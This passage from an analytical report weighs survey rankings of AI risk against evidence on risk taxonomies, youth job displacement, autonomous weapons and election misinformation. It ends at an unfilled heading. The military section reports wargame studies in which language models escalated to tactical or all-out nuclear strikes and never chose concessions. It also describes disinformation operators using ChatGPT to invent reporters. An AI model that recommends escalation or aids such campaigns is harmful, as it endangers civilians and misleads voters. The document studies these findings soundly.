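Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by both cause and harm, wherever the original document gives enough detail. For the cause, they record whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the result was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after the AI was deployed. For the harm, they use seven domains, which they divide into 24 subdomains:

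- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction, such as overreliance on AI
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, uses two classifications because some frameworks sorted risks by cause and others by specific hazard or harm, and the two approaches wouldn't fit into one scheme. The Forum's list overlaps for much the same reason. In that version, which covered 65 documents, 34% of the risks were intentional, 35% were unintentional and the rest were unclear, so the Forum's phrase "intended or unintended" combines two groups of about equal size in the literature. The average framework mentioned only eight of the 24 subdomains, and none mentioned them all, so AI risk specialists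 also differ widely in what they include.

The repository can't replace the Forum's ranking, because how often a risk appears in documents is a poor measure of its severity. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems, similarly criticizes the repository as "a map of the territory" that doesn't show how to measure any particular risk. For a separate study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative has since asked 272 experts to rate the 24 subdomains.

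A much shorter classification comes from an assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, group eight risks into three categories:

| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
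| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers only "emerging risks" from the most advanced general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the new edition to complement other assessments, so their omission doesn't mean that the experts considered them minor. The report also has no separate heading for military AI, which is a major part of the Forum's chapter.

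"Systemic" risk has different meanings in different sources. Bengio and colleagues use the term for risks from the widespread use of AI across society, such as a fall in demand for office workers. The EU's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. An epidemic that terrorists caused with AI's help could therefore be systemic under the Act, but it would count as malicious use in the International AI Safety Report.

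### Where does a disinformation campaign belong?

Suppose a government uses a language model to write thousands of posts by invented voters, all claiming that a neighbouring country's election is rigged. Bengio and colleagues would put this under "influence and manipulation", within malicious use. If criminals used the same model to promote a fake investment, they would put it under "AI-generated content and criminal activity" instead.

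In the MIT scheme, the campaign belongs under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", and is classified as caused by humans, intentional, and occurring after deployment. If a chatbot accidentally gives voters the wrong polling date, the error belongs under "false or misleading information", according to the definitions on the repository's website (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*).

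MIT's 24 subdomains reduce the ambiguity, but some cases still fit more than one. If the government tailors each post to its reader's existing beliefs, the case could also fall under a separate subdomain for personalised misinformation that undermines a shared sense of reality. Someone more interested in the model's ability to persuade might choose "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which compares MIT's scheme with a classification based on Reddit comments, matches political disinformation partly to that subdomain.

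The campaign fits two risks on the Forum's list, because it is both an intended negative consequence of AI and a deliberate spread of false information. Which risk respondents count it under matters more here because it affects the ranking. If many respondents had campaigns like this in mind when scoring both misinformation and AI, two of the top five ten-year places partly reflect the same fear. If they counted such campaigns only under misinformation, AI's 5th place understates how worried they are about AI.

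## How does the survey's concern compare with the evidence on job displacement?

Jobs are the easiest part of the AI category to check against data, because statistical agencies and payroll companies count them every month. So far, researchers have found a clear hiring gap for young workers in some US occupations and very little effect on total employment. These findings fit the low two-year score for AI. They can't tell us whether respondents are right about 2036, but they show what would have to change for that concern to prove correct.

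### Exposure, lost jobs, missing jobs and the labour share

Public debate about AI and work mixes up four quantities, and one of them can be large while the others are close to zero.

Exposure is the extent to which AI could do, or help with, the tasks that make up an occupation. Researchers usually measure it by having people or a language model rate each task in a catalogue of work tasks. Some count the tasks that people bring to chatbots. Neither method shows whether employers will reorganise work around the technology, or what they will do with the time saved. Employers surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) estimated that people perform 47% of work tasks without the help of technology, and expected that share to fall to about a third by 2030. They also expected the number of jobs to grow.

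Job losses can be tracked through dismissals, benefit claims and surveys of workers. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion. Such answers are rough because people often don't know why their employer let them go.

Some jobs disappear without layoffs, as when a firm doesn't replace a junior accountant who leaves. The person it would have hired never finds out. Researchers can only estimate these missing jobs by comparing exposed occupations with others that should have grown at the same rate, so the result depends on the comparison group.

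The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay:

labour share = hourly pay / (price of output × output per hour)

Labor's share of income falls when pay grows more slowly than the value of what an hour of work produces. This can happen even when everyone is still employed, and the figure doesn't show who lost out or why.

### The 170 million and the 92 million

In its 2026 report, the World Economic Forum notes that most companies expect AI to transform their business, then gives an estimate of 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced ones by 2030. These totals combine the effects of technological change, the green transition, trade and geopolitical tensions, demographic change and economic uncertainty, so they don't measure the effect of AI alone. Farm work is the occupation expected to grow most, by 35 million jobs, which the World Economic Forum attributes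 mainly to the green transition.

| Trend | Jobs created by 2030 (millions) | Jobs displaced (millions) | Net (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trends together | 170 | 92 | +78 |
| Broadening digital access | 19 | 9 | +10 |
| AI and information processing | 11 | 9 | +2 |
| Robots and autonomous systems | not given | not given | −5 |

Reading the totals as AI figures therefore overstates the jobs that employers expected AI to create by a factor of about 15, and the jobs they expected it to displace by a factor of ten. The AI figures are also uncertain, because the chapter's net effects for individual trends add up to about 34 million jobs, less than half of the overall net gain of 78 million. The chapter doesn't attribute the rest to any single trend, and AI may account for some of it.

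The method also has limits. The World Economic Forum asked employers which roles they expected to grow or shrink, then scaled up the answers using employment data from the International Labour Organization. The result covers 1.18 billion workers, and the Forum warns against treating it as comprehensive. Employers may know their own plans fairly well, but they can't report the plans of companies that don't exist yet. They also answered before January 2025, and AI changes quickly.

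### Half of entry-level office jobs

The 2026 report also gives a much more pessimistic estimate, that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and perhaps raise unemployment to 10–20%. The World Economic Forum doesn't say in the text whose estimate this is, but its endnote cites an Axios column by Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen dated 28 May 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a Fortune headline that attributes the warning about jobs to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

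The Forum cites no study, model or survey to support the number, so it is best read as one well-informed person's judgement. Amodei sees new AI systems before the public does, so he is better placed to judge what they can do than how fast banks and law firms will change their hiring. His company also sells the technology, and predictions like this may attract customers as well as regulators' attention.

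The warning appeared less than three months before the Forum's survey opened, so some respondents may have had it in mind. The period it covers ends around May 2030.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed US evidence comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked full-time employees at firms that use the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million people each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and measured how employment had changed since November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

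Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall, compared with what would have happened if the exposed occupations had kept pace, is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young people mostly reflects differences in hiring rather than job losses. The rate at which they left or lost their jobs fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations. Base pay followed similar trends in both.

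Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on this automation measure, and the association weakened with age. Other possible causes, such as high interest rates, wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

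The gap has grown, but the headline figures are not directly comparable. An earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 16% decline after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. The newer 19% comes from the simpler comparison above, which gave 15% in July 2025. The firm-adjusted estimates became more sensitive to the choice of method after the researchers improved their data processing, which is one reason to be careful with both headline figures.

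Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Three of the objections they discuss seem serious.

Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, so something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, could also explain the gap in employment growth. Young people's employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cut this gap to nine points, which was only weakly significant. In a second sample, the same control cut the gap from 19 points to six, which was not significant. The researchers reply that education may be part of how AI reduces young people's employment, because language models are best at the kind of written-down knowledge that degrees teach. If so, the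 control removes some of the effect they want to measure. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right, so the effect is best reported as a range.

Occupations exposed to AI also boomed in the pandemic, and they started losing ground before ChatGPT was released. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, the most exposed fifth gained about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since lost about 30. That leaves it about 17 points below its relative level in 2018–2019, and the decline continued for more than three years after the pandemic gain was gone. A return to normal is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

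The third problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only two in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, and the margin of error for the two-point gap includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the household survey. The 19% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for the whole US economy.

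Interest rates look like a weaker objection, since controlling for them barely changes the estimate. The role of remote work is more contested. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll data and still found a link with AI.

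### Why other studies find so little

Several studies have looked for an effect on the labour market as a whole and found almost none. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale and the think tank Brookings measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and they describe more stability than disruption in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. An update from Yale in October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

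These results are compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall among those workers lowers total employment by at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

A study of the whole workforce could easily miss a change that small, even though it matters a lot to people looking for their first job.

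The absence of a clear rise in unemployment is harder to dismiss among recent college graduates, who should be the most affected. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the US government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates' unemployment with that of older graduates and young people without degrees in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the labour market. It didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to either group. The rate is nearly two percentage points higher if it includes people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

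The two studies may differ partly because they count different things. If a graduate who would once have become a junior programmer takes a job in a shop, Fairlie and Wu count that person as employed, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count one fewer young worker in an exposed occupation. Both counts would be correct, and the harm would be a worse start to a career rather than unemployment. The household survey also covers far fewer young workers than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

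Evidence from France is consistent with the US payroll data. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily do or assist with. Contract terminations also fell, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

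A business guide by Digital Applied (2026) summarizes two more studies that found little or no effect. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no detectable rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, a notable result given their chief executive's warning. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on pay or hours among 25,000 workers in Denmark, but their data cover AI adoption in 2023 and 2024, when the tools were much weaker.

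Some employers may be dismissing workers as well as hiring more slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman and colleagues on benefit claims in California, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

A review in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim harm to particular groups. It does seem too early to say that AI is the cause. But the review seems too cautious about whether a gap exists, since both the US payroll data and the French study show that young people's hiring has slowed more in occupations exposed to AI than in others.

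### Official figures for late 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment still fell to 4.0% because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. One economist Rainey quotes read this as a shortage of workers, which is roughly the opposite of displacement. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the stall to high interest rates and inflation. Heavy investment in AI helped manufacturing add 13,000 jobs that month.

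Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew while hours worked stayed the same, as one would expect if AI were taking over work. But figures for a single quarter are noisy, and over a full year productivity grew by 2.4%, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947.

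The labour share may be the most worrying of these figures. It was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI could lower it by replacing workers, or by bringing large profits to companies that sell chips and computing power, even if nobody lost a job. Factors unrelated to AI, such as workers' weaker bargaining power or less competition between firms, could also lower it.

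None of these statistics separates firms that use AI from firms that don't, so they can't show how much of a change is due to AI. They can rule out some claims, for example that AI had already caused mass unemployment in the United States by late 2026. But the unemployment rate could stay steady even if AI were harming new graduates.

### What would a high ten-year score have to assume?

A respondent who gave AI a 6 or 7 because of jobs must expect the next decade to look quite different from the last three years. A rough calculation shows how different. Suppose AI displaces a fixed share of jobs every year, and new work eventually replaces all of them, but only after a delay. Once the process is under way, the share of jobs missing at any moment is

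jobs missing = share displaced per year × delay in years.

Employers expected AI to displace 9 million jobs by 2030, which is about 0.15% of the 1.18 billion jobs each year. If replacement jobs came four years later, about 0.6% of jobs would be missing at any time. That would be painful for those affected but hard to call a global catastrophe. About 6% of jobs would have to be missing to raise US unemployment from 4% to 10%, the lower end of Amodei's range. With the same delay, AI would have to displace 1.5% of jobs a year, ten times the rate that employers expected worldwide. This assumes that displaced workers keep looking for jobs, but as the November figures show, many people leave the labour force instead.

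The speed of adoption therefore matters as much as what AI can do. If every lost job comes back after four years, spreading the same losses over twenty years instead of ten halves the number of people out of work at any one time. Adoption is also uneven. The World Economic Forum cites an estimate that 27% of working-age people in North America use AI, compared with 9% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Most of the studies above cover rich countries, whereas the survey is about global harm.

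New work is the hardest of AI's effects on employment to predict. Earlier technologies eventually created occupations that nobody had foreseen, so pessimists about AI have to argue that this won't happen again or that it will take much longer. Their argument is strongest if AI can learn the new tasks as quickly as people can, because new jobs for people would then never make up for the lost ones, and the shortfall would keep growing.

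Governments could make the same job losses far less damaging through unemployment benefits, retraining and public hiring, and they could also slow AI adoption by law. Two respondents who agree about AI's effect on employment could therefore reasonably give different severity scores if one trusts governments to respond and the other doesn't.

Some published figures should change these judgements well before 2036. The most informative is probably the employment of experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI. If the gap affects only people in their early twenties, AI may be making some careers harder to enter without replacing the people already in them. A similar gap among 40-year-olds, together with rising dismissals, would be much stronger evidence of displacement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure, so such a change would soon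 be visible.

The gap for young workers widened by about four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach roughly 35% by May 2030, and it would have to widen almost twice as fast to reach 50% by then. Even a 50% gap would only show a shortfall relative to other occupations, which is weaker than Amodei's claim. If the gap stopped growing while AI use kept rising, that would be a good reason to lower a severity score for jobs. Several years of fast productivity growth with a falling labour share and fewer people in work would be a reason to raise it.

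## How does it compare with the evidence on autonomous weapons and military AI?

Claims about military AI are harder to check against data than claims about jobs, because armies don't publish how often their software selects targets or whether those selections are correct. The public evidence consists mainly of draft rules, brief accounts of current wars, and experiments in which language models play out nuclear crises. This evidence fits the low two-year score for AI fairly well, but it helps much less in judging the ten-year score, because the worst outcomes have never happened.

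### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The definition that governments have negotiated in most detail comes from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. People may still set the target's parameters. The group's chair explained at a later meeting that a system still qualifies if it selects on its own which objects to attack within a given class, according to a UN transcript.

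A drone that searches an area for radars and attacks any it finds therefore meets the definition. Software that suggests targets for an officer to approve does not, even if the officer approves each one within seconds, and neither does a language model that summarises intelligence for a commander. Both are military AI, and both could contribute to people's deaths. The definition also doesn't mention AI, so a weapon that follows simple fixed rules could qualify. So a count of autonomous weapons would miss much of the military AI that worries the World Economic Forum and might include some weapons that use no AI.

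A single word in the definition can change how many weapons it covers. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes a September 2025 dispute over whether to add "identify" to a draft that mentioned only selecting and engaging targets. The chair put the word back in the next version, according to the group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. If a system must perform all three tasks to qualify, the longer wording covers fewer weapons.

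The word "can" may matter even more, because a drone with an autonomous mode qualifies even if its operator never switches that mode on. Researchers could therefore correctly count thousands of autonomous weapons in a war but only a handful of autonomous attacks.

### Attacks on the wrong target

The military scenarios in the 2026 report involve three kinds of harm: attacks on the wrong target, escalation too fast for leaders to stop, and destructive power in the hands of small groups.

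A weapon that chooses its own targets compares what its sensors detect with patterns it has learned or been given, and attacks if the match is close enough. The World Economic Forum warns that this can fail if the data are biased or if conditions on the battlefield differ from those in training. Keeping a person in charge doesn't remove the danger, because officers under pressure may trust the software too much, and an enemy could use generative AI to fake orders or battlefield footage.

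A weapon can also recognise an object correctly and still kill the wrong people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gives the example of a bus that briefly carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that this kind of error is much less likely with tanks, missiles or warships, which are military objects by nature. The ICRC also sees a significant risk that weapons aimed at people would attack fighters who are wounded or surrendering.

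ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality". Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) mentions their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives a more cautious account, citing activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in some instances but not widely.

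None of these accounts describes a particular attack, names a weapon or gives a death toll. The activists' statement is probably the most informative, because people campaigning for a treaty have little reason to play down how common the weapons are. The public evidence therefore suggests that the weapons had been used by late 2026, on a limited scale and with an unknown number of mistakes.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

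In the World Economic Forum's early-warning scenario, a misread missile test starts a war before leaders can intervene. The Forum also says that some countries are starting to use AI tools in managing nuclear stockpiles and in parts of nuclear command.

Researchers have studied how language models behave in simulated crises because they can't run such experiments with real armies. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

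In 95% of the games, at least one side launched limited strikes with tactical nuclear weapons. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated what GPT-5.2 had chosen. No model picked any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Threats didn't work well, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

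*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found a far weaker tendency to use nuclear weapons. The study gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation, and varied the wording and the country the model was advising. It ran every question five times and collected 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

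The two results are closer than they look, because Payne reports the share of whole games while Jensen and colleagues report the share of single answers. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47, or 47%.

This comparison is rough because decisions in a crisis aren't independent, but it suggests that a small risk per decision can become a large risk per crisis if a model makes many decisions. Other differences could explain the remaining gap between 47% and 95%, since Payne's models had an opponent, a history of broken promises and a game to win.

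There are good reasons not to read either study as a forecast:

- Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", with fictional states and game-like conditions for victory.
- The framing had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadlines came with different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the scenario.
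- *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* points out that Payne ran every game in English. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.
- The answers are unstable. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation questions, and 24% of questions produced a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations.
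- Neither study put the same scenarios to people. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates whether the cultural associations of a language in the training data can make a model more restrained. Even if they can, a safeguard that depends on the language of the question would be fragile.

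Previous research also found instability. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which five models each controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it.

The experiments measure how willing models are to escalate. They don't test the World Economic Forum's early-warning scenario, in which automated systems react to each other before anyone can stop them. Jensen and colleagues also note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The results are more relevant to bad advice than to a machine launching missiles. They are still a warning for any government that wants advice from a model, because a commander who asks once wouldn't see that the model might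 have answered differently a minute later.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model would make catastrophic decisions in military use.

### Destructive power for small groups

Small groups could gain destructive power by obtaining weapons that an army had developed, through theft, illegal sale or copying the software, or by using AI to design their own, including biological weapons. The World Economic Forum thinks the danger is greatest where the line between national militaries and criminal groups is blurred. Governments might welcome the confusion, because they could blame an attack on a group with only loose ties to them.

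This mechanism has the weakest public evidence. The ICRC warns that armed groups, criminals and terrorists could acquire autonomous weapons, but it bases the warning on experience with other weapons, not on documented attacks. The comparison is reasonable, and software is easier to copy than a missile. However, a group would still need drones, explosives and people who could make them work together, and a biological attack would also require laboratory skills. The ten-year score depends more on how much AI lowers these barriers than on whether an attack has already happened.

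### Why the harm is hard to measure

Secrecy is the most obvious problem with the evidence, but publishing every strike still wouldn't settle what part AI played. The damage from a drone looks the same whether a pilot or a computer chose the target. If an officer approved a software suggestion after a few seconds, investigators could reasonably blame the officer, the software or the commander who set the pace of approvals.

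Researchers would have to compare attacks with and without autonomy in similar conditions to find out whether it makes mistakes more common. For example, armies might use autonomous drones mainly where jamming cuts the link to a pilot, and those areas could have unusually few civilians. A low death toll would then reflect the location as much as the technology.

The worst outcome would be the use of nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers. As Payne points out, this has not happened in about 80 years of experience with these weapons, but that record doesn't show that the risk is low. If the annual probability *p* had been constant, the chance of 80 years without such an event would be (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, which falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 3.7%. The record is therefore compatible with an annual risk anywhere from close to zero to about 3.7%, and the higher figure would mean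 a 31% chance over ten years. The record also comes almost entirely from before advanced AI, so it can't show how much AI changes the risk.

### Could precise weapons save civilians?

Military AI might also reduce harm. A machine doesn't panic, get tired or want revenge, and it doesn't have to shoot first to protect its own life. Better sensors could distinguish a tank from a lorry at a greater distance, and a more accurate weapon can carry a smaller explosive. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia argued that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm and said it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia has an interest in this conclusion, though its argument may still be right.

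The ICRC replies that promoters of new weapons often make such promises, yet today's most technologically advanced wars have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair challenge to the promise, but it doesn't prove that precision fails, because older weapons might have killed even more civilians in the same wars.

A stronger reply is that accuracy and good judgement are different things. A precise weapon reliably hits the bus it has chosen, even if the passengers are now schoolchildren. Precision can also change how often armies attack:

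civilian deaths = number of attacks × civilian deaths per attack.

If autonomy halved the deaths per attack but made attacks so cheap that armies carried out three times as many, total deaths would rise by 50%. The argument for precision is most convincing for weapons that attack only tanks, radars or missiles away from civilians. The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, so the two sides disagree less about these weapons than about those that target people.

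### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Countries have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The treaty's expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair said the agreed elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. Before the session, the International Committee of the Red Cross had criticised the draft for not banning weapons that target people and for dropping a rule that would have limited targets to objects that are military by nature.

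On 21 November, the treaty's members agreed to develop possible rules by 2028 but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Geo News reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. One diplomat from a country in favour of new laws called the result "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

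The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. ABC News notes that this tends to produce weak compromises. The ICRC points to a more encouraging precedent, in which a protocol to the same treaty banned blinding laser weapons before they were widely used. Autonomous weapons will probably be harder to restrict, because armies already use some and a software update could turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one.

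According to the World Economic Forum, major powers are rushing to use AI across their armed forces because each fears falling behind, which favours quick deployment over careful testing. The Forum also thinks adequate international rules are unlikely to arrive in time. Even if the Geneva talks produce rules by 2028, governments would still have to adopt and enforce them, which could take much of the time left before 2036.

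### A rare catastrophe in an average score

An average severity score is poorly suited to a risk like this, even if respondents remember to count it under AI instead of armed conflict. Suppose a respondent expects a 98% chance that military AI kills 10,000 people by 2036 and a 2% chance that it helps to start a war that kills 50 million. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem. The expected number of deaths is

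0.98 × 10,000 + 0.02 × 50,000,000 ≈ 1,010,000.

About 99% of that total comes from the unlikely war. Now suppose the respondent would rate the milder outcome 2 and the war 7. The weighted average on the survey's scale is

0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 7 = 2.1,

which rounds to 2. The possibility of war multiplies the expected deaths by about a hundred and leaves the severity score unchanged, because the war is 5,000 times as deadly as the milder outcome but its rating is only 3.5 times as high.

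A score from 1 to 7 represents the harm from job losses better than the harm from military AI. In the previous section, severe displacement was roughly ten times as large as mild displacement, a range the scale can represent tolerably well. For military AI, most of the expected harm may come from an outcome so unlikely that it barely changes the score.

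## How does it compare with the evidence on information integrity?

Survey respondents rank misinformation and disinformation 2nd over two years and 4th over ten, so they see it as far more urgent than AI itself. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests less cause for alarm, at least about beliefs and votes. Chatbots can change people's minds in experiments with paid participants, but they seem to have much less influence in everyday use. The effect on trust could be more serious, but there is much less evidence about it.

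### Four things to measure

Misinformation is false information, whether or not the people spreading it know that it is false. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive, such as a false election date that a campaign invents to keep its opponents at home. A neighbour who gives you the wrong date by mistake is spreading only misinformation. Information integrity is broader. A society has it if people can find accurate information and have good reason to trust it, so it can suffer even when nobody believes a lie, for example if voters stop trusting genuine recordings.

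Claims about the threat often mix up four quantities:

- how much false content exists
- how many people see it
- whether it changes their beliefs or votes
- whether it makes them trust true information less

Fake posts do little damage if nobody reads them, and even one that millions of people see may convince almost none of them. The World Economic Forum's definition covers only false information that spreads widely and makes people distrust facts and authority, so it would exclude a lie that decided an election without making anyone more distrustful. The loss of trust that the definition requires is harder to measure than how many fakes are made, how many people see them, or how many people they convince.

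### How much false content is there?

Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that US campaigns spent $187 million promoting such ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. That implies they spent less than about $62,000 in 2024, so the multiple mostly shows how rare these ads used to be. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had counted nearly 170 ads by early October, with average spending of almost $500,000 per ad.

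These figures measure the spread of AI, not the spread of falsehoods. A campaign can use AI to make a harmless cartoon, or deceive people with real footage without using AI.

Covert operations are clearer cases of disinformation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian effort that OpenAI reported stopping in October 2026. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. That is a tiny number compared with the world's daily news output, and it doesn't show how many people read the stories.

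Chatbot companies can also count suspicious requests. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week, or roughly five, broke the company's election rules. That is too few for a precise estimate, and anyone planning a disinformation campaign may prefer a tool with fewer restrictions.

### How many people see it?

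Few Americans seem to have relied on chatbots for election information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used one for information about the 2026 election. In Anthropic's sample, 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%.

Other data give a higher figure for politics in general. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that 5% to 18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political, according to Bode and Groome. But people asked for facts much more often than for judgements.

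Social media is harder to assess because people see posts there without asking for them. According to the World Economic Forum, the share of Americans who name social media as their main source of news rose from 4% in 2015 to 34% in 2025. More people could therefore come across false posts by accident, but these figures don't measure how many did.

### Wrong answers about voting

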